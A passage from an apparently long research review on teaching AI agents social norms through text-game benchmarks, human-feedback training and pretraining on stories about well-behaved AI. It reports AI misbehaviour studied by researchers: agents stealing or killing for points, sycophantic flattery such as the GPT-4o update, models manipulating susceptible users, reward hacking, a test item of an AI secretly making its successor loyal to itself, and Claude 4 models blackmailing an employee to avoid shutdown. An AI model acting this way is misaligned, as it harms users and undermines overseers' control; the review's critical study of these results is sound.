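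The proposer learns from records of people playing over 500 games and of programs that play 31 games perfectly, none of them among the 25 test games. For each recorded command a in context c, Delphi estimates the probability that the command is bad. The training then multiplies that example's weight by

1 − P(bad | c, a).

Suppose half of the recorded players in a stranger's kitchen take the silver and half leave it. Suppose also that Delphi gives a probability of 0.8 that taking it is bad and 0 that leaving it is bad. Taking the silver then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and leaving it has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so a proposer that fits these weights exactly suggests theft one time in six instead of one in two. If every recorded player took the silver, the weighting would change nothing in that scene, because the records would contain no alternative.

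The weighting also leaves the agent's task reward unchanged. If the proposer makes ten independent suggestions, a command with a one-in-six probability appears among them 84% of the time, and an agent trained on the score will learn to pick it if doing so earns points. However, the proposer leaves out very unlikely wordings, so a strong enough negative judgment from Delphi can remove a command.

GALAD did less harm than any of the agents it was compared with and earned slightly more points. These harm figures don't account for severity and include harm to the agent itself, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

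| Agent | Harm | Completion | Harm per percentage point completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIL, which follows hand-written rules | 2.74 | 0.89% | 3.08 |
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| CALM with the ETHICS classifier | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| The same, with a proposer trained on GALAD's data | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a 25% reduction in harm, but this is harm per percentage point of the game completed. Harm itself fell by 15% compared with the next best agent.

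In the fourth row, adding the records of perfect play raised harm by 46%, even though the classifier was still in place. Demonstrations of how to win these games often include theft or violence, and the proposer learned to suggest them. GALAD used the same records, weighted by Delphi, and did 42% less harm than the fourth-row agent.

The researchers also reversed the weighting so that the proposer favoured harmful commands. Harm rose to 2.20 and completion fell to 3.49%. They conclude that behaving well sometimes helps with the task. This is plausible in games where other characters offer help, but the difference in completion is about a quarter of a percentage point, and the reversed agent scored slightly higher than CALM with the ETHICS classifier.

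### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with over 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a menu instead of typing, so no program has to propose commands. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, by researchers at the software company Kitware, describes three groups of labels:

- Thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including killing, stealing, deception and breaking promises.
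- Four kinds of power, which cover the player's physical, economic and social influence and effect on people's wellbeing.
- Disutility, which counts the scenes in which the player makes other characters worse off.

Gaining power is not wrong in itself, since earning a wage increases it. The benchmark reports each total as a percentage of the total for an agent that chooses at random, so 100 means the two are equal.

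The survey *AI Deception* (2023) summarises the original findings. Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails achieved the most goals and behaved unethically most often. The language model GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between achieving goals and behaving ethically.

The Kitware researchers found the same conflict when they trained agents on ten of the games. Training on the game score raised the share of points earned from 12% to 30%, but also raised violations to 162 and power to 164. Part of this increase may come from agents playing for longer, because the benchmark counts violations per game instead of per scene. The extended version of *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* notes that agents sometimes go round in loops, which changes the length of a game. Results also varied widely between games. For killing, the standard deviation was 190 around a mean of 162,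 so a few violent games account for much of the average.

### Steering a finished agent

Retraining an agent whenever someone wants different behaviour is expensive, so the Kitware researchers adjust its choices after training. They train a separate classifier for each label, using games that are not in the test set. In each scene, the classifier's scores become a set of probabilities P_norm that favours the options least likely to be violations. The agent then chooses according to

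π(a) = (1 − α)P_task(a) + αP_norm(a),

where P_task comes from the agent's own estimates of how many points each option will bring. At α = 0 only the game score counts, and at α = 1 only the classifier does.

The main rival is an agent with an "artificial conscience", which has a classifier lower its estimates for harmful actions during training.

| Agent | Points earned | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
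| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on the game score | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.2 | 19.2% | 106 | 103 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |
| Choosing by the true labels | 13.1% | 82 | 89 |

The researchers conclude that their steering method produces more ethical behaviour than training with an artificial conscience. This is true at higher values of α, but steering then greatly reduces the score. The agent with the conscience kept 93% of the points and removed 91% of the violations above the random level. At α = 0.2, steering led to the same number of violations but far fewer points. At α = 1, the steered agent earned no more points than random play.

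This comparison is somewhat unfair to steering, because each steered agent avoids only one kind of violation and the table averages over all of them. Steering does better on the violation it targets. An agent steered away from deception at α = 0.5 scored 79 for deception, compared with 98 for the agent with the conscience, and one steered away from killing at α = 1 scored 50 for killing, compared with 102.

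Steering probably lowers the score so much because it adds the two sets of probabilities instead of multiplying them. Suppose a scene has three harmless options, and the agent gives the best one a probability of 0.9, while the classifier gives each a third. Multiplying would keep the best option at 0.9 after normalisation, but adding with α = 0.5 lowers it to about 0.62. If a puzzle needs ten such moves in a row, the chance of solving it without a mistake falls from 35% to less than 1%.

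Adding the advice has an advantage over multiplying by it when the agent strongly favours an offence. The robot that steals 99% of the time still steals 92% of the time after its probabilities are multiplied by advice of 0.1 for stealing and 0.9 for buying. Adding the same advice with α = 0.5 lowers this to about 55%.

The classifiers also raise many false alarms. The stealing classifier detects 98% of thefts, but theft is rare, and the published scores imply that only about one in 16 of the choices it flags is a theft. These false alarms are less of a problem for steering, because it depends on how the options in one scene compare. A classifier that overestimates the risk of every option equally still steers the agent correctly. Steering at α = 0.5 reduced the stealing score from 134 to 93, but with only ten very different games, the reduction was not statistically significant.

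The same method can undo an agent's training. When the Kitware researchers steered the agent with the artificial conscience towards killing, its killing score rose from 102 to 163 at α = 0.8, about the same as for the agent trained on points alone. They present this as a way to correct an agent that has learned the wrong values, but anyone who can adjust an agent's probabilities can also use it to remove good behaviour without retraining the agent.

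### One moral score or several

In one scene from MACHIAVELLI, the player can either break a wounded man's neck or take his water and supplies and leave him alive. An agent steered away from killing robs him instead. Across the games, the Kitware researchers found that killing and physical harm tend to fall when deception and spying rise, and vice versa. They suggest that lying is often the milder alternative to violence in these games. Separate scores let a designer see this trade-off, which a single immorality score would hide, and decide which offence is worse.

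Sagar, in *Patronus*, a study from Delft University of Technology, builds separate scores into the agent. It uses five of the Jiminy Cricket games and moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has an opposing vice, such as cheating for fairness. A language model, Qwen3-14B, labels the morally significant events in the games with these virtues and vices. The agent then lowers its estimate for an action by

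10 × Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ),

where each label is 0 or 1 and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. An act that shows a virtue therefore gets a bonus.

Sagar takes the weights from surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. An act labelled only as cheating carries a penalty of 2.73 for the liberal agent and 1.98 for the conservative agent. The agents' behaviour barely differed. The liberal and conservative agents both accumulated a cheating score of 0.16, and the moderate agent 0.14, although the liberal agent was penalised most for cheating. Sagar suspects that this is due to chance during exploration. The games also give the agents few opportunities to behave differently, since 64% of the labels concern harm and less than 1% concern loyalty. The labels record why an act is wrong, but the experiment does not establish that changing the weights gives an agent a different moral character.

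### When the same labels shape and grade an agent

Sagar's agent with equal weights completed almost as much of the games as CALM (6.29% against 6.55%), with about a third as much vice per percentage point completed. But the agent was guided by the same labels used to evaluate its behaviour, which gave it an advantage. CALM had no moral guidance, and the ETHICS classifier was trained on different examples.

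In the game *Enchanter*, a warning, for instance about quicksand, stops players who try to walk into danger. Qwen3-14B mislabelled these attempts as care, apparently because the warning is caring. The agent therefore got a bonus for trying to walk into danger, and the results counted each attempt as a virtue. Without *Enchanter*, all the agents' virtue scores are close to zero. The reduction in vice remains, but it depends on labels from the same model. Sagar checked 150 of the labels personally, fully agreed with 71% and rejected 19% outright.

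Jiminy Cricket keeps the two roles further apart. Its classifier learned from everyday scenarios, while students wrote the labels that grade the agent. The agent hardly ever takes an action that the classifier flags, so it would have looked almost perfect if Hendrycks and colleagues had graded it with that classifier. Graded with the students' labels, it has an immorality of 1.90. The separation is incomplete, because some researchers helped create both ETHICS and Jiminy Cricket and may have overlooked the same things in each.

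In the MACHIAVELLI experiments, the classifiers are trained on different games from those used to test the agents, but both sets of games are labelled under the same scheme. Suppose an agent commits 20 thefts, and the labels omit five in which it "borrows" something that it will never return. A classifier trained on such labels will probably miss these thefts too. If steering then removed all 15 labelled thefts, the measured reduction would be 100%, but the actual reduction would be 75%. If the agent instead replaced each labelled theft with this kind of borrowing, the actual reduction would be zero. People could detect this by reading the games afterwards and judging them without the labels.

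### What an offence in a story shows

Even careful moral labels can differ from readers' judgements. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowd workers 210 labelled scenes from Jiminy Cricket, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers found 81% of them morally significant. They agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad in 67% of scenes, but on the full label, including severity and who was affected, in only 24%. The researchers therefore left severity out of their harm score. Some of the disagreement arose because the students who labelled the scenes marked an act such as breaking into a house as bad whatever had happened before.

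A bigger difficulty is that breaking a norm in a game may not be wrong. *Zork* gives players points for burgling a house, and people who do this in the game do not usually burgle real houses. The older agents each learned to play a single game and can do nothing outside it, so there is little reason to ask what they would do elsewhere. Their scores are evidence about training methods, showing that training on points alone can produce harmful choices and that a classifier trained on other texts can reduce such choices in games the classifier has never seen.

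Language models are different because the same model can play a game and do real work. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the Infocom games for up to 500 steps. It measured progress by checkpoints in the story because the games' built-in scores often reward exploration instead. The older completion figures rely on those scores, so they are weaker evidence of progress.

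| Model | Progress | Progress with hint booklets | Harm | Harm with hint booklets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 18.7 | 17.2 |

Even these models, which newer ones have since replaced, got much further than CALM or GALAD. At least some of the harm they did was unnecessary for progress. Grok 4 and o3 got equally far without hints, but Grok 4 did over 60% more harm. With the official hint booklets, o3 got almost twice as far as it did without them and did slightly less harm.

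The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter includes both MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests among its safety tests for leading models. Using them this way assumes that a model which harms fewer fictional characters will also behave better elsewhere. But a model might recognise that it is in a game and play the villain because the story calls for one, or behave well in a game and still cheat at a programming task. Researchers could test whether the models that do the most harm in these games also log invalid sales to meet a quota in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' test. None of the studies of these games makes such a comparison.

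## Learning norms from human feedback on behaviour

Students could label every harmful act in the text games because the source code lists everything a player can do, but nobody can list everything a robot might do in a pharmacy. In learning from human feedback, people instead judge what the agent does during training. Their judgements, usually choices between two examples, train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a given behaviour. The agent then learns from the predicted rewards.

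### Choosing between two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this cheap enough for agents that need thousands of hours of practice. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. They could also rate the clips as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Three processes run at the same time:

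1. The agent acts in its environment and learns from the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices people have made so far.

The reward model gives each step a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

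P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose ten people compare a clip of a robot queuing with a clip of it pushing in, and nine prefer the queuing. The model gives the odds of preferring the queuing clip as exp(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards for the queuing and pushing-in clips. To match the observed odds of 9 to 1, the fitted reward difference must be ln 9, or about 2.2. Adding 5 to both totals would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the difference.

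Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Predicted agreement therefore never exceeds 95%. Under this assumption, the same nine choices out of ten give a difference of ln 17, or about 2.8, because random answers account for some of the disagreement.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, without giving the agent the true reward. On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to agents trained on the true reward. On the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. The agent improved at most of the games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the same kind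 of agent trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

People can also use comparisons to teach behaviour for which no reward exists. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. The car in Enduro learned something closer to a social norm, keeping level with the traffic instead of passing it, from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so they knew exactly what they wanted to see.

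### Approval instead of habit

The corridor example also gave ln 9, because nine in ten walks went around two people talking. Maximum-entropy inference uses the same exponential formula but applies it to what walkers did. The number here describes what observers prefer, which is more direct evidence of a social norm.

However, the fitted difference in reward measures how widely people agree, not how strongly they object. Suppose nine people in ten prefer queuing to pushing in, and nine in ten also prefer queuing to robbery, because the tenth misread the clip. Robbery then gets the same reward as pushing in. Comparing the two directly would give them different rewards, but the program has to show people that pair of clips.

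As with other norm rewards, a designer who adds the fitted reward to a task reward must choose how much weight to give it. Christiano and colleagues avoid this choice by using no task reward, which leaves the judges to balance speed against manners. To judge that balance in a queue, the judges would need to see whole visits rather than two-second clips.

Short clips also leave out context. A customer who walks to the front of the queue looks rude unless the clip shows the others waving her through. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison, though less useful per frame. The reward model can lack context too, since the one for the Atari games receives only the last four frames. If the wave came earlier, such a model cannot use it, even when the judges do.

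### The agent has to misbehave first

Recordings of honest customers never show a robbery, but people giving feedback can reject one as soon as they see it. However, the agent has to commit the robbery first, at least in simulation.

An offence may also be too rare at first for anyone to see it. Suppose one clip in 1,000 contains a theft early in training. In 700 comparisons people watch 1,400 clips, and there is about a 25% chance that no clip shows a theft. The agent may then learn to steal later, when theft turns out to save time.

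Christiano and colleagues tested giving an agent all its human feedback at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. They conclude that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns. This is affordable for games, since they estimate that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. But a robot learning in a real shop can harm people each time it finds a new way to misbehave.

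Human feedback also depends on the judges noticing the offence. If a robot steals money from a bank and uses it to buy medicine, a clip showing only the purchase makes it look like an honest customer. The judges would approve, and the reward model would learn to reward whatever led up to the purchase, including the theft.

### Several norms and one judge

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) uses demonstrations to learn what each norm requires and people's comparisons to infer how much weight each norm's reward should get, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues had to choose the weight λ for Pac-Man by hand.

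The first stage uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to infer a separate reward from each demonstrator's recordings. A network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from an agent's, while the agent learns to make its steps harder to distinguish. This network then provides the reward. The program rescales each reward by the total that the imitating agent earns, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger. A designer can also add a task reward.

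In the second stage, a new agent learns from a weighted sum of these rewards, in which no weight can be negative. The program begins with every weighting equally likely and repeats three steps:

1. It trains the agent for a while on the average of the weightings, in proportion to how likely each one is.
2. It asks a judge to compare two of the agent's recent trajectories.
3. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to raise the probability of weightings that predicted the answer.

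Suppose trajectory A helps three people and cleans one tile, while B helps one person and cleans three tiles. Each act earns 1 from the relevant reward. A weighting of 0.8 for helping and 0.2 for cleaning gives A a total of 2.6 and B a total of 1.4, which implies a 0.77 probability that the judge will choose A. Under the opposite weighting, that probability is 0.23. If the judge chooses A, the odds of the first weighting over the second increase by a factor of about 3.3.

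To save questions, the program looks for pairs where the weightings, taken together, give each answer an equal chance. (Two identical trajectories also meet this test, although the answer would teach the program nothing, so the method works only if such pairs are rare.)

Peschl and colleagues tried the method in two grid worlds. In one, Emergency, six people are lost in a burning room. The agent earns a task reward for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher, and it learns from 50 demonstrations to rescue people. The judge prefers the trajectory that saves more people and breaks ties in favour of more time at the extinguisher. With 25 comparisons, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained by Christiano and colleagues' method with 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people on average but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher.

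Delivery is larger, and the agent has to divide 50 steps between delivering packages, helping people and cleaning tiles, while avoiding stepping on vases. One set of demonstrations shows helping and the other shows cleaning, and both avoid the vases. Peschl and colleagues ran the method with many priorities, and most of the trained agents closely matched the requested ratio. The agents broke more vases when deliveries had a higher weight, because the delivery reward ignores vases.

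In another test, without the delivery reward, the judge always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned rewards favour avoiding them and no mixture of the two with non-negative weights favours breaking them. The judge therefore cannot train the agent out of behaviour that all the demonstrators share, whether it is a good norm or a bad habit such as walking between people who are talking.

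The comparison with Christiano and colleagues' method favours MORAL, which also had demonstrations and the task reward. In Delivery, the other method's agent was trained to prefer trajectories similar to MORAL's results. Programs produced all the demonstrations and answers. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agents matched the requested priorities much less closely, and human judges are likely to be inconsistent too.

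### Written answers first, comparisons second

Language models also learn from demonstrations before they learn from judgements. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company usually starts by training a model to copy ideal answers written by people or existing models, which is behaviour cloning. It then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, including for whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Developers commonly get the last kind of reward from a model fitted to people's comparisons of answers.

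The combination of demonstrations and comparisons predates chatbots. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes how Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to Christiano and colleagues' method in 2018. They first trained the agent on the demonstrations, then added the demonstrations to the comparisons, assuming that people's behaviour is always better than the agent's. This assumption is risky for norms, because a demonstrator who pushes into a queue would count as better than an agent that waits its turn.

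During reinforcement learning, developers usually limit how far the model moves from where it started. The model maximises

E[r] − (1/β) × KL,

where r is the predicted reward, KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and a larger β allows more movement. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

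Small biases in the reward can therefore have large effects. Suppose a user writes that everybody jumps the queue at pharmacies, so it must be fine. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting, the trained model agrees about 40% of the time at β = 1 and about 83% of the time at β = 3.

### Raters who prefer agreement

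Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users. The 2023 study *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed which of 23 features of an answer predicted people's choices in a public set of comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so training on these comparisons encourages both sycophancy and truthfulness.

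In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compare answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. They show that when the optimisation is weak and the reward model fits people's choices exactly, training increases agreement if the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are positive. This condition can give a different result from a majority vote. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs, and 99% prefer the correction in a tenth, the log-odds add up to 9 × 0.41 − 4.60, or about −0.9, so the reward favours correction even though agreement won nine of the ten pairs.

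To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief to each. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the mistake on the questions where agreement had scored higher on average, and more likely to correct it on the rest.

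*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker effect in three sets of human comparisons. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the strongest preferences for agreement often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The two results are compatible because Shapira and colleagues tested only questions where the user was wrong. People often have good reason to prefer an answer that agrees with them, but it becomes a problem when a reward model learns to reward agreement itself.

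In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. The update changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this case how much the ratings contributed.

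The checks before release also relied partly on approval. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days after finishing the release.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that users' ratings might be especially risky because raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. A user who rates the answer to their own question is likely to share any mistake in it. They expect ratings from people other than the user to lead to less flattery, but they have not tested this.

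### Flattery about how people treat each other

The most direct evidence about social norms comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every selected post, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often, apparently by 48 percentage points.

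In one of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those given the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. Cheng and colleagues recorded what participants said they intended to do, but did not check who later apologised.

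Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward a model for making people less willing to apologise, and the other person in the quarrel would have no say in the ratings.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because so few users were affected, an average over all users would hardly show the manipulation.

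### Too much optimisation

A reward model only estimates what people want, and its errors, such as rewarding flattery, matter more as the agent gets better at maximising the reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model kept producing apologies, which earned high rewards, until training collapsed.

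Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 by using a stronger reward model as a substitute for people's true preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their formula for choosing the highest-scoring of n answers. If D stands for a quantity that grows with log n, the true reward is

d₀ + d₁√D − d₂D,

where the d's are constants. With d₀ = 0, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 0.5, for example, the true reward rises to 2 at D = 4 and falls back to 0 at D = 16. The score from the weaker reward model can keep rising throughout, so it gives no warning. The same review reports that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, shows the same pattern, sometimes before it has gone through the data once.

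### Remedies

The obvious remedy for flattery is to penalise it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more likely to agree with false beliefs. In the pharmacy example, where agreeing earns 1 more than correcting, the penalty is 1, which returns the rate of agreement to the starting model's 20% but no lower. They have not trained a model with this penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced flattery. The penalty needs a program to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes as well.

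Other methods make the reward model harder to exploit or keep the agent closer to its starting point. *PIRA* (2025) reviews several, including averaging a group of reward models, which it describes as only partly robust. Tightly limiting how far the agent can move from its starting point reduces exploitation but also restricts what it can learn.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting one bias in a reward model can strengthen another. If developers correct a reward model that favours long answers, the model trained on it may learn to give confident or flattering answers instead. The paper recommends testing each correction on answers from at least two models after optimisation, and reporting any change in length, confidence and flattery. A test on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias, because the new problem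 appears only once a model optimises the corrected reward.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when users like the model. It gave no figures for how much these changes helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the final model against human judgements not used in training. For flattery, those judgements depend on whom developers ask and what they ask. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering answers, while the Reddit community, which had no stake in the quarrels, had judged the same kind of behaviour to be wrong.

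## Training language models on stories of acceptable AI behaviour

Developers can add stories to a language model's training data, so stories can influence the model while it is still learning to predict text, before it has produced any behaviour for people to judge. They do not have to match events with actions or decide how much reward each event earns, both of which Harrison and Riedl did for Quixote.

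### How a story changes the model

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a text x₁, x₂, and so on, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a story contains the sentence "The robot reached the queue and waited", and the model gives "waited" a probability of 0.2. That word adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss. Training then adjusts the model so that "waited" becomes more likely in that place.

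The same model later produces behaviour by continuing a text. If a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant and describes a queue, its continuation depends partly on what AIs did in the text it learned from. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when it plays such a part its "alignment prior". (A model is aligned, roughly, if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it does not.)

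Developers can use text about good behaviour at different stages of training. They first pretrain the model on hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from the web. Often they follow this with midtraining, a shorter stage that uses better data. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples, usually conversations but sometimes stories.

Written principles can also guide reinforcement learning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes constitutional AI as a method that uses feedback from an AI to shape behaviour according to specified principles. The AI giving feedback uses the principles as a grading standard, and the model being trained does not have to predict them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an updated "constitution" for Claude in January 2026, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*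 (2026). Anthropic also generates stories and other documents from this constitution, so the same principles can be used to train a model in several ways.

### AI characters in pretraining text

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. One model trained on this text unchanged. For another, the researchers removed most documents that mention AI. Two more trained on the unchanged text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents showed AIs behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

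The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries. Other language models wrote them to fit particular test questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The test has 2,671 of these "article" questions, plus 1,503 "textbook" questions that had no documents written for them. Every question offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one article question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

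The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The models in the last column were also fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations and trained with direct preference optimisation, and their instructions describe them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
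| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, most of which remained after later training. Adding the documents only at the end, in an extra billion tokens that were half synthetic, worked about as well and used a tenth as much synthetic text. Average scores on seven standard ability tests fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

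Documents about badly behaved AIs had less consistent effects. When they were added throughout, they raised misalignment slightly on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After the later training, that model behaved better than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove with later training. But when they added the same kind of text at the end, the harm was large and persisted after the later training.

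A model that simply misbehaved as often as the AIs in relevant documents do would not show this difference. Lowering such a model's rate from 45% to 9% would take four good documents for every relevant one already there, since 0.45/5 = 0.09. The amounts of good and bad text were about equal, so adding the bad text instead should have raised the rate to (0.45 + 4)/5, or 89%, but the observed rate was 51%.

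Removing text about AI from the pretraining data reduced misalignment. However, the filter flagged 9.3% of the data, including neutral technical writing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of films and novels about evil machines. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

Two sets of actual stories did much worse than the synthetic documents written for the test questions. One set was 5,219 works of public-domain fiction with a good AI written in, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, and these averaged about 169,000 tokens each. The other was 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Most of a novel's words are about scenery, plot and other characters, and they count as much in the loss as the words about the AI. The novels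 were also much less like the test than the synthetic documents were, so the comparison does not show whether length or relevance mattered more.

### Stories written from Claude's constitution

Anthropic had more success with fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) aimed to correct a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, the models learned from a company's emails that an employee was about to shut them down and that he was having an affair. They sometimes blackmailed him. Two similar tests gave them a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

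The researchers think Claude 4's safety training covered too few situations where a model acts by itself, using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI.

They therefore trained a base model, one that had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. The control was the same base model fine-tuned on the same conversations, but without the stories. The stories significantly reduced misalignment on the three tests, although none of them was about blackmail or the other situations tested.

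In a larger experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a collection of documents about the constitution. Many of these stories describe ordinary but difficult conversations with users. In them, the AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm, while the narrator describes what it thinks and feels. Quixote's tree of events would have left out this narration. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. The best large mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

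Some of the stories' benefit may come from training on more text. The blackmail rate kept falling as the researchers increased the collection to 350 million tokens, and they mention no control in which other documents replaced the stories. They are also unsure whether the emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work.

To find out whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, they trained three versions of a small Claude model, but not a fourth, on documents about the constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the three trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. This is better evidence that the effect lasts than Tice and colleagues have, because their study used no reinforcement learning. But none of the four versions isolates the effect of the stories, and the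 rewards favoured the same sort of behaviour as the documents did.

### A replication with mostly null results

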